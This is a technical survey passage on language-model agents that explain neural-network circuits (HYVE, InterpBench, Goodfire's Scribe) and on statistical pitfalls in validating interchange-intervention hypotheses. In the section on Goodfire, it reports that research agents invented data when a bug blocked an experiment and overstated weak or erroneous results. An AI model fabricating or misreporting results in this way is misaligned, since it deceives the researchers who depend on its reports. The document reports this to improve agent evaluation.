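A language model that can run code can also test its own labels. Khan and colleagues built HYVE ("hypothesize, validate, explain") to do this. HYVE takes a few input-output examples and an already identified circuit, meaning the list of components that matter for the task. It then uses a language model in five stages, repeating the first three for each component.

1. **Observe.** The language model plans some measurements of the component, writes Python code to make them and summarises the results in words. It may not intervene on the network yet.
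2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes what the component computes, which positions it reads and what it contributes to later components. It has not yet seen the list of possible labels, so the list can't restrict its ideas.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, states what should happen if the hypothesis is right, runs the experiment and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. An ambiguous result should count as a refutation.
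4. **Classify.** Once it has been through all the components, it gives each one a label from a fixed list and a one-sentence description.
5. **Summarise.** It describes how information flows through the circuit and what task the network performs.

If a test refutes a hypothesis, HYVE returns to the second stage and adds the refuted claim to the prompt so that the language model can propose a different one. It allows three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code in each observation or validation stage. If no hypothesis passes, HYVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation.

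Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the MLP in the running-fraction network gave an output for x that was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were less than 0.1 apart. It hypothesized that the MLP detects x, and tested this by replacing the MLP's output for an x with its output for another letter, and vice versa. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 usually means a complete change from one answer to the other.

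This experiment is close to an interchange intervention, and HYVE's code library includes functions for running one. But HYVE states its predictions in words, so the language model that proposed the claim must also judge whether the result fits. Given the equation for F_t, a program could calculate the expected answer and compare it with the network's output. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also describes component roles in words.

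### A benchmark with planted ground truth

Scoring these explanations requires networks whose algorithms are already known. Khan and colleagues took theirs from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to implement known algorithms. Its creators start with a program in RASP and use Tracr to compile it into a transformer. Compiled networks have unrealistic weights, so the creators then train another transformer to match the compiled one.

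Strict interchange intervention training swaps activations between inputs and adjusts the weights until the network gives the expected answers. It also penalises the network if components outside the intended circuit affect the output. The finished network resembles an ordinary trained one and comes with a map linking each program variable to the component that represents it.

Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks, which perform tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. They left out two networks for indirect object identification because a language model might remember the published analysis of that task. The 84 circuits have 163 components in total, with an average of about two and a maximum of ten. The team traced each component back to its variable in the program, then gave it a written description and one of five labels:

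| Label | Type of component | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms a value at one position | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Combines two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property of one input | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Copies content between positions | 11 |

Every network in the benchmark has an executable causal model, its RASP program, and the benchmark's makers trained the network to pass interchange interventions on that program's variables. Khan and colleagues could have asked HYVE for a program and measured its IIA. They scored labels and descriptions instead, which is easier but doesn't test whether the components' roles together form a working algorithm.

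### Results for four language models

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each scored the written descriptions, and the lower score counted. A partially correct role description earned half a point. In a check on 17 components from ten networks, these scores agreed well with two human raters' scores. The human raters also scored the validation plans for those components, from 0 for a plan that did not test the hypothesis to 2 for one that tested it fully.

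| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Estimated cost per network | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | Self-hosted |

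The label scores look better than they are, because calling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64 per cent) without any experiment. Qwen's 67 per cent is only 3 points above this baseline, and even Claude's 79 per cent is only 15 points above it. The role descriptions are a harder test, and no language model reached 60 per cent on them.

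Task descriptions are also weak evidence about the inside of a network, because HYVE sees examples of its inputs and outputs. HYVE's instructions even give these examples priority if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the networks, using the same language model in both. Each described the task correctly 77 per cent of the time. But Claude Code ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the 31 networks, and for four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

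HYVE's experiments improved the language models' scores. Claude's score for task descriptions fell from 75 to 57 per cent without the observation stage and to 65 per cent without validation. Its score for role descriptions fell from 58 to about 50 per cent when either stage was removed. The gains were smaller for GPT-5.4 and close to zero for Qwen. Most of each score therefore came from the language model's initial hypotheses.

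### Failures in validation

Khan and colleagues attribute most failures to validation, because the three commercial models' hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations. On the same 17 components, one of the researchers rated how well the observations supported each hypothesis, though a well-supported hypothesis can still be wrong. All three commercial models averaged 1.94 out of 2, compared with 1.41 for Qwen, whose hypotheses often included details that were not in the observations.

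In validation, GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans often tested only part of the claim. Many of the coding errors were simple, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and miscounted positions. Better tools and stronger language models should make these errors less common.

Weak plans are harder to fix. For the running-fraction network, one plan for testing whether the attention head averages the indicators was to replace the head's output with its mean value and measure the damage. This can show that the network needs the head, but the replacement would cause damage whether the head averages evenly or favours x. A plan based on the equation for F_t would swap the first indicator and check whether the result is 3/4.

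The ranking of the plans is uncertain because it is based on 17 components and the two raters often disagreed about what counts as a full test (kappa = 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An executable model would leave less to the raters' judgement, because anyone could calculate whether a proposed pair separates two hypotheses.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

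Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a network that nobody had built around a known algorithm. They asked Llama-3-8B to complete sums of the form A + B + C and gave HYVE ten components to explain. Five were attention heads that carry the numbers to the final token. The other five were later components, four of which appeared to represent the answer but had little or no effect when removed. The team established the roles by hand with interventions on 99 prompts, and three people rated HYVE's descriptions:

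| Language model | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often described a component that contained the answer as one that produced it. The output of the last MLP, for example, strongly indicates the correct sum, but removing that MLP lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 per cent. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small networks with planted algorithms, but that success did not carry over to this case.

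Claude's work on one attention head shows the value of feeding refuted claims back to the proposer. Claude first hypothesized that the head was a main carrier of C. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, so Claude rejected the claim and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with two others that carry C, and accuracy fell well below what it was with only those two removed.

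The role labels suggest a simple causal model in which three variables hold A, B and C at the final token and the output is their sum. The team's own interventions come close to testing it. They changed one number in the prompt and copied the output of the head that carries it into the original run. If that head alone carries the variable, Llama should return the new sum:

| Number changed | Main head that carries it | New sum returned |
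|---|---|---|
| A | Layer 16, head 21 | 98.0% |
| B | Layer 15, head 13 | 47.5% |
| C | Layer 15, head 3 | 2.0% |

All three heads are labeled "primary transfer head", and the label is correct for C even though the swap almost never works. The backup heads still carry the original value of C, so an alignment would have to include them and swap them all together. HYVE scores each component separately, so an agent can describe every head correctly without identifying which heads jointly carry a variable.

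### Programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had language models write programs rather than just labels. Each program takes a sentence and predicts how one attention head distributes its attention over the tokens. They generated programs for all 1,664 heads in four language models, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, at a cost of about $150.

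A program's score measures how much its predicted attention overlaps with the head's actual attention. For every pair of tokens, take the smaller and the larger of the predicted and actual weights. The score is the sum of the smaller weights divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one token and 0.2 on another, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The language model then receives the sentences with the best and worst scores and revises the program once.

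The program that the language model wrote for a head was rarely the one that fitted it best. In GPT-2 small, a program written for a different head fitted better in 96 per cent of cases, and choosing the best program from the whole library raised the mean overlap from 0.46 to 0.61. In TinyLlama, choosing from the whole library raised it from 0.28 to 0.67. The language model's hypothesis about any one head was often poor, so much of the success came from generating many candidates and selecting among them.

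Hayes and colleagues also ran the networks with programs in place of some heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent. But many of the heads mainly attend to the first token and contribute little, and in TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs was no better than deleting them.

The team calls these replacements interchange interventions, but they use no source input. The program receives the same sentence as the head and supplies the attention weights. This tests whether the program can replace the head, but not what any intermediate variable does. Each program also reads the sentence directly instead of variables computed by earlier components, so changing an earlier variable could not affect it, and joining the programs would not produce a causal model of a task.

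### Goodfire's library and research agent

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released causalab, a library for the part of the process that HYVE and Hayes and colleagues leave out. It runs interchange-intervention experiments from a causal model that a user writes in Python. As of March 2026, its documentation, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, listed three files for each task: one for the causal models, one for generating pairs and one for the token positions to try. The library then uses DAS or another method to look for the causal model's variables in a language model. The documentation did not mention an agent that writes these files.

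Goodfire described its research agent, Scribe, in October 2025. Scribe writes and runs code in a notebook, where a large model can stay loaded between experiments. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports that Scribe searched a genomics model for biologically meaningful features and found one for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already identified. Goodfire also released a set of practice tasks, including circuit discovery and probe analysis. Scribe doesn't write a causal model or measure IIA in any of Goodfire's examples.

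Goodfire found that its agents tended to be too optimistic about their results. Some invented data when a bug blocked an experiment, described a weak score as a "meaningful signal", or accepted perfect accuracy that was due to an error. A second language model acting as a critic helped, but human review remained the main bottleneck. Goodfire points out that agents writing software can run a test suite, while research has no such automatic check. Expected answers from a causal model could partly serve as one.

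### The missing step

Each system covers part of the loop from hypothesis to test to revision:

| System | Who or what writes the hypothesis | Form of the hypothesis | Main test | Revision after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Clustering algorithm and language model | Graph with labels | Predicting each cluster's record from its label | None; keeps the best of several labels |
| HYVE | Language model | Role labels and descriptions | Interventions chosen by the language model | Up to three hypotheses |
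| Programs by Hayes and colleagues | Language model | Code for one attention head | Overlap with real attention; replacing the head | One revision |
| causalab | Person | Executable causal model | Interchange interventions | Left to the person |

No published system seems to use a language model to write an executable causal model of a whole task, generate the pairs, test that causal model with DAS or activation patching, and revise it in response to failed swaps. The missing step, between HYVE and causalab, is turning a set of claims about components into a single program that computes an expected answer for every swap.

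For a language model, choosing the variables and deciding which components together carry each one are probably harder than writing the code. The model of the running fraction needs only two rules, and language models already write the much longer code that HYVE's experiments require. A language model would also have to use a list of failed swaps to work out what its program lacks, as a person did in Li and colleagues' bucketing experiments.

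InterpBench would be a good place to try this. An agent could receive one of the networks and its circuit, write a program, and get back the input pairs on which the network's output differed from the program's. Researchers could then measure the program's IIA on new pairs and compare its variables with those in the original RASP program.

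## Why a high score does not by itself confirm a generated hypothesis

Suppose a language model writes a program for a task, DAS finds a location for each of its variables, and the network gives the expected answer on 95 per cent of swaps. It is tempting to conclude that the network runs that program. The conclusion needs several premises:

1. The agreement comes from the network and not from the alignment.
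2. No incompatible program would score as well.
3. The swap changes the answer through the pathway that the network uses on ordinary inputs.
4. The score is not just the luckiest of many.
5. The program also describes the network on inputs unlike those in the test.

These premises matter for hand-written hypotheses too, but people usually test only a few of those and often have another reason to believe them, such as an existing account in cognitive science. When a machine generates hundreds of candidates, the score may be the only reason to believe any of them.

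### When the alignment does the work

DAS can only rotate the activation vector before it swaps coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction is looser and allows any alignment that can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further restrictions, any algorithm for a task fits any network with an IIA of 1, given five assumptions:

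- The possible inputs can be numbered, as strings of text can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The three-number addition task, where the expected answer for the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6) was 12, shows how this can happen. Every input has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently complex alignment can identify both inputs like a lookup table. After the swap, it can convert the altered variables back into any activation vector for which the network outputs 12. The alignment has then in effect done the addition, so the network may never have computed x + y.

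The theorem proves only that such an alignment exists. To see whether training would find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the equality task, rotations had fitted the two better hypotheses well in early layers but much worse in the third. The reversible network fitted both almost perfectly in every layer. It also reached an IIA above 0.80 on a network with random weights, where chance is about 0.50. IIA for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object stayed near 0.50 with every alignment, probably because the reversible network was too small to fit it.

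The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, and the hypothesis had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. Models of every size tested reached an IIA of 1.00 before any training, when they couldn't do the task at all. These models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs outside the cases the theorem covers.

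One reply is to allow only linear alignments, such as rotations. The Pythia results give this some support, because the IIA of linear alignments rose roughly with the model's own accuracy and came close to 1 only after full training. But the restriction would reject a correct hypothesis whenever a network stores a variable non-linearly, as some recurrent networks do when they repeat sequences. Linear alignments also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task.

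Sutter and colleagues recommend linear alignments when there is reason to expect linear representations. In other cases, they see no principled way to balance an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who use probes debated the same problem years earlier and never settled it.

A more practical safeguard is to test the alignment on new material. When the training and test prompts for indirect object identification had no names in common, IIA on the test prompts was low. The alignment had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable, which new pairs made from the old names would not have revealed.

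### When several hypotheses pass

Equivalent algorithms can pass the same test even when the alignment is simple. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The team, at Université Grenoble Alpes, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways.

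In one search, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of units that could carry its variables. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 different placements with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. In the other search, they started from circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to label the units as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

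The larger number is weaker evidence about interchange interventions than it seems, because the labels only had to fit the network's activity on ordinary inputs. In one circuit from a similar network, a unit receives NAND (not both inputs are true) and NOR (neither is true). The team's list includes one interpretation in which the unit computes "NAND or NOR" and another in which it copies NAND. Without a swap, these always give the same value, because NOR is never true when NAND is false. A swap can make NOR true while NAND is false, and the two interpretations then make different predictions. The list for this circuit has 24 interpretations, but they assign only six different patterns of values to the units over the four possible inputs.

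The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed interchange interventions. The test can still rule out hypotheses. In the similar network, the team tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and only four had a placement with perfect IIA. But a proposer that stopped at the first success would have reported just one of those four as the answer.

Ignoring the added noise, XOR has only four inputs and so 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which leaves few chances to distinguish between formulas. Larger networks made the problem worse, with the median number of perfect placements rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in that experiment had exactly one perfect placement. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

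Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and the team doubts that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They also ask whether the explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that passes could be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but not for someone who wants to know which intermediate steps it takes, because the explanations disagree about those steps.

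### Swaps that work through an unrelated pathway

An intervention can have the predicted effect without touching anything that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a swap combines two directions in activation space:

- a disconnected direction, which differs between base and source but has no effect on the output
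- a dormant direction, which can change the output but has the same value in base and source

A layer might have two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant. Suppose its activations are (−1, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 0), but the output stays the same because nothing later in the network uses that coordinate. Swapping the second changes nothing either, since it is 0 in both runs.

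DAS can also choose the diagonal between them, the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Along this direction the base has the value −1/√2 and the source has 1/√2. The swap adds the difference, √2, along v:

$$(-1,\,0)+\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}}=(0,\,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. The change depends on the first coordinate, so the network appears to read its variable there.

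Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2-style indirect object identification and in factual recall. In the indirect object task, DAS found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to carry the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLPs that lie between two components that pass a variable from one to the other. But they also used DAS to find a direction for the same variable in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They don't reject the method, but they conclude that a successful swap needs additional evidence.

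Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments. The two groups disagree partly about whether a faithful direction may include a component that has no effect on the output.

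The small "p and q" network from the background section shows that an ineffective component isn't enough to reject an alignment. The network's output depends only on the sum of two hidden units, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. The correct direction for p is (0.94, 0.34), and because these numbers differ, part of the direction has no effect on the sum. This example is not a full illusion in the sense of Makelov and colleagues, since the rest of the direction is active on ordinary inputs.

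*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests an absurd hypothesis on Pythia-1B, that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. In English, "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" both take "is". The alignment was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. After the alignment was trained, swapping in a feminine subject made plural verbs more likely, because the alignment had connected a direction that separates men from women to another that controls the verb. The paper shifts the question to whether these two directions are related in the network's normal computation.

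They found the same pattern for a hypothesis that researchers take seriously, the carry in two-digit addition. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1 8B, their alignment changed the sum by ten, as expected, much more reliably than a rotation did. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Backup components might have compensated for the loss, so this alone doesn't prove that the model ignores the subspace. But the same kind of alignment could also use the carry to add or subtract numbers other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

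They also moved base runs to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the output at each one. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. Sums with and without a carry lay apart, but all were in a region where moving the run did not change the answer. The answer changed only along a perpendicular direction.

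These checks are useful but incomplete. The team defines "causally unrelated" informally, and in the gender example they could rely on their knowledge of English. For a task whose algorithm nobody knows, it may be unclear whether two directions are related. Finding that an alignment is spurious also doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Llama may represent the carry somewhere else, or non-linearly.

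### The best of many candidates

Automation adds another problem because it makes candidates cheap. Suppose a proposer generates 100 worthless hypotheses for a yes-or-no task, each with a true IIA of 0.50, and scores each on 100 independent pairs. The standard deviation of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

If 100 worthless hypotheses have independent scores with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or between 0.62 and 0.63. A single worthless hypothesis has only a 0.6 per cent chance of reaching 0.63, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 45 per cent.

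More pairs reduce this effect quickly:

| Pairs per candidate | Typical best of 100 worthless candidates | Typical best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Candidates usually outnumber programs. Testing seven hypotheses at 12 layers, as in the addition experiment by Pîslar and colleagues, already takes 84 attempts. Different token positions, subspace sizes, random starting points and revisions add more. Selecting inputs after seeing which swaps succeed, as Li and colleagues do in bucketing, also requires new inputs for a fair score.

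The simplest remedy is to choose the highest-scoring hypothesis on one set of pairs and score it again on a fresh set. A hypothesis that won only by chance would then score about 0.50. The fresh pairs should come from new inputs, because pairs that share inputs are not independent tests. For example, 100 inputs can form 10,000 ordered pairs, but these amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests.

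If all candidates must share one set of pairs, a correction for their number is necessary. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a confidence interval for IIA that extends on either side of the measured score by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of independent pairs and δ is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true value. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. For a risk of 5 per cent and 100 pairs, the margin is 0.14 for one candidate and 0.20 for each of 100. A best score of 0.63 is therefore compatible with a true IIA of 0.50. A margin of 0.05 takes 738 pairs for one candidate and 1,659 for 100, so the correction costs little compared with generating the candidates. It assumes that the list was complete before anyone saw the scores. An agent that revises its program after seeing failed swaps breaks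 this assumption and needs fresh pairs.

An agent might also check the score repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks good. To account for this, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the agent checks. The simplest kind widens the margin at 100 pairs from 0.14 to 0.26. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest kind.

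None of this helps if the score measures the wrong thing. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed image classifier agreed with the original on 99 per cent of tests when each internal coordinate had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped. At a 50 per cent chance, agreement fell to 69 per cent. Both figures are sound estimates, but they measure different things, so a researcher has to choose the kind of swap before seeing the results. A large search also tends to find hypotheses that score well because of a weakness in the test. In the logic task, for instance, a location with no influence scored 0.81, and testing more pairs would only confirm that score.

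### Baselines and penalties for complexity

One baseline that can expose such weaknesses is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is equally high there, it is not evidence about what the trained network learned. This baseline would have exposed the flexible alignments on Pythia. It would not reliably expose the problem with the carry in Llama, because a spurious alignment can use directions that exist only after training.

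Another baseline is the score of the best rival hypothesis, given the same choice of locations and the same amount of training. A score of 0.90 gives little reason to prefer a hypothesis if a rival scores 0.89. Asiaee recommends testing both hypotheses on the same inputs and swaps, then calculating an interval for the difference between their scores. This interval is usually narrower than the interval for either score.

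A complex alignment can compute the expected answers itself, so it makes sense to report IIA for a series of alignments from simple to complex. A complex hypothesis can also memorise the test, because an agent that adds an exception to its program after every failed swap will eventually fit all the swaps it has seen. Penalising the program's length discourages this, but it can't determine which of two short programs is correct when both predict new swaps well, since networks do not always implement the shorter one.

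### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If a hypothesis describes how a network reaches its answers, it should help predict when those answers will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on five tasks: indirect object identification, the price-bracket task, facts about cities from RAVEL, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and a task about unlearning Harry Potter. For each task, they took a causal model from earlier research and used familiar inputs to locate its variables in the language model. They then changed the inputs in ways that made the language model less accurate, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or using names from another language, and tried to predict which of its answers were correct.

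Their better method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows for the price task:

1. Run the model on the unfamiliar prompt and record its answer.
2. Copy the activations that carry the causal variable from this run into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check how strongly the altered runs favour the answer from step 1. If they do so consistently, predict that the answer is correct.

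The idea is that if an answer follows from the usual variable regardless of what else is in the prompt, the model probably computed it in the usual way. The other method, value probing, trains a classifier to distinguish the variable's values and measures how far an unfamiliar input lies from the boundary between them. The variable's value is unclear for an input near the boundary, so the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

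Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, they did significantly better than the earlier methods, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent.

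This is good evidence that variables found with interchange interventions can be useful beyond the inputs used to find them, but weaker evidence that the network implements any particular algorithm. People had written and checked all the causal models in advance, and the baselines were confidence scores and ordinary probes, not rival causal models. An equivalent algorithm might predict errors just as well. The test of a generated hypothesis would be harder if its program also had to predict which wrong answer the network gives.

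A low IIA on unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily refute a hypothesis, because the network may have switched to another method. If so, its accuracy will probably fall on the same inputs. If IIA drops sharply while the network still answers correctly, either the hypothesis was too narrow or the alignment had learned details of the original prompts, as it did with the names.

### A protocol for accepting a generated hypothesis

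The following protocol is a synthesis of these sources. None of them proposes it as a whole, and nobody has tested the combination.

1. **Fix the claim.** Write the hypothesis as a program and check its ordinary outputs against the network's. Before running any swaps, choose the inputs, the kinds of swap, the permitted alignments and the score that would count as success.
2. **Divide the inputs into three sets.** Use one for proposing hypotheses and training alignments, one for choosing between candidates, and one for the final test. Where possible, give each set different names, numbers or wording.
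3. **Record every attempt.** Include failed programs, revisions, layers, token positions, subspace sizes and random restarts. Start with rotations and report how the score changes if the alignment becomes more flexible.
4. **Run the baselines.** Repeat the search on a network with random weights and on the strongest rival hypotheses, with the same budget. Also calculate the score of a location that has no influence.
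5. **Test one candidate on the final set.** Include random pairs as well as pairs on which the rivals disagree, and report the two groups separately. With 738 independent pairs in a group, the margin of error is at most 0.05. The whole interval should lie above the baselines, and the interval for the difference from the best rival should exclude zero.
6. **Examine the pathway.** Remove the subspace and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. Check whether ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding answers, and whether the altered activations resemble ones that occur naturally.
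7. **Predict unfamiliar cases.** Change the format or content of the inputs, write down which answers the hypothesis predicts and where it expects errors, and then run the network.

The result determines how strong a claim is justified:

| Result | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| No better than the baselines | None |
| Rivals score equally well | The network is consistent with any of these hypotheses |
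| Swaps work, but the pathway looks unrelated | The subspace can control the answer |
| All checks succeed except on unfamiliar inputs | The hypothesis describes the network on inputs like those tested |
| All checks succeed | The hypothesis is the best supported of those tried, at the stated location |

If the candidate hypothesis fails and the proposer sees which swaps went wrong, the final test set becomes training data, and the next version of the hypothesis needs a new test set.

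## Telling discovery from recall and guessing

A fresh test set can show whether one hypothesis holds up. Anyone who wants to use an agent on many networks also needs to know how far to trust the agent, because nobody will run every check on every hypothesis. An agent can do well on known cases by interpreting its experiments correctly, by remembering a published analysis, or by guessing the most obvious way to do the task. Skill at interpreting experiments should carry over to a network that nobody has studied, but memory won't, and guessing will work only if the network does the task in the obvious way.

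Researchers have used three yardsticks to score such agents:

- published human findings about the same network
- planted ground truth, where the experimenters built the mechanism themselves
- measures that need no reference answer, such as whether components that the agent groups together can stand in for one another

### Six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* is the most detailed test of using published findings to judge such agents. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that human researchers had already explained.

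The agent receives 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and it explains one component at a time. One of its tools numbers the tokens in a prompt, and another shows which tokens an attention head attends to. A third, the logit lens, shows which next tokens a component's output makes more likely. The agent can also run activation patching with a source prompt it chooses. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and picks experiments to decide between them, often using prompts it writes itself. Claude then uses the finished explanations to group the components by function, without running further experiments.

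| Task | What the network does | Network | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Names the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object identification | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Completes a date range with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Supplies the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
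| Coloured objects | Recalls the colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Recalls which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The baseline was a one-pass system that ran all the tools on 10 of the prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and gave Claude all the results at once. Claude then had to explain the component without asking for anything more.

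GPT-5, an OpenAI model, acted as the judge. It read each explanation and chose the published description that fitted best. Three metrics follow from this set-up:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose explanation GPT-5 matches to the right published group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the explanation of a whole group.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the explanations. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, then counts the components that fall in matching groups.

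For the second metric, every component in one of the agent's groups inherits the published label that GPT-5 chose for that group. If the agent makes m groups, and this label is right for r_j of the n_j components in group j, the score is the average share of right labels:

$$\text{cluster score}=\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1}+\frac{r_2}{n_2}+\dots+\frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

If three of the four heads in one group have the right label, and both heads in another group do, the score is (0.75 + 1)/2, or about 0.88.

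Haklay and colleagues analysed every component three times and grouped the results of each analysis five times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Both systems scored fairly high on the three metrics, though neither agreed consistently with the published analyses. Surprisingly, the agent did only about as well as the one-pass baseline.

Some of these scores can be high even without an experiment. In the greater-than circuit, the two published groups are the eight attention heads, which find the starting year, and the four MLPs, which do the comparison, so sorting the components by type gives a perfect grouping. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 entries belong to one group, so giving every head that group's description would score 62.5 per cent on component functionality.

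The tie with the baseline means either that choosing experiments added little on these tasks or that the metrics couldn't register what it added. Some evidence supports the second explanation. While studying a head that copies the recipient's name, the agent tried a sentence about a company and a client, found that the head didn't respond the same way, and concluded that it works only for human names. The baseline can't run such a test. But GPT-5 only has to pick one of six descriptions, so extra findings don't affect the score, whether they are correct or false.

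### Disputed labels

The published descriptions are also less certain than an answer key should be. One head in the Pythia circuit is labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. They found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. This is too often to be an accident, but it shows that the label is not a full description. An agent could therefore lose points for accurately describing the head's other behaviour.

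They found a similar problem in the entity-tracking circuit. Its largest group consists of 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the object in the queried box and copy it to the output. Across 500 examples, only 12 of these heads gave the correct object the most attention more than half the time. One of the others gave it the most attention in 17 per cent of examples, and its output most strongly favoured a wrong object in 66 per cent. The group may still fetch the value, but the description doesn't fit every member.

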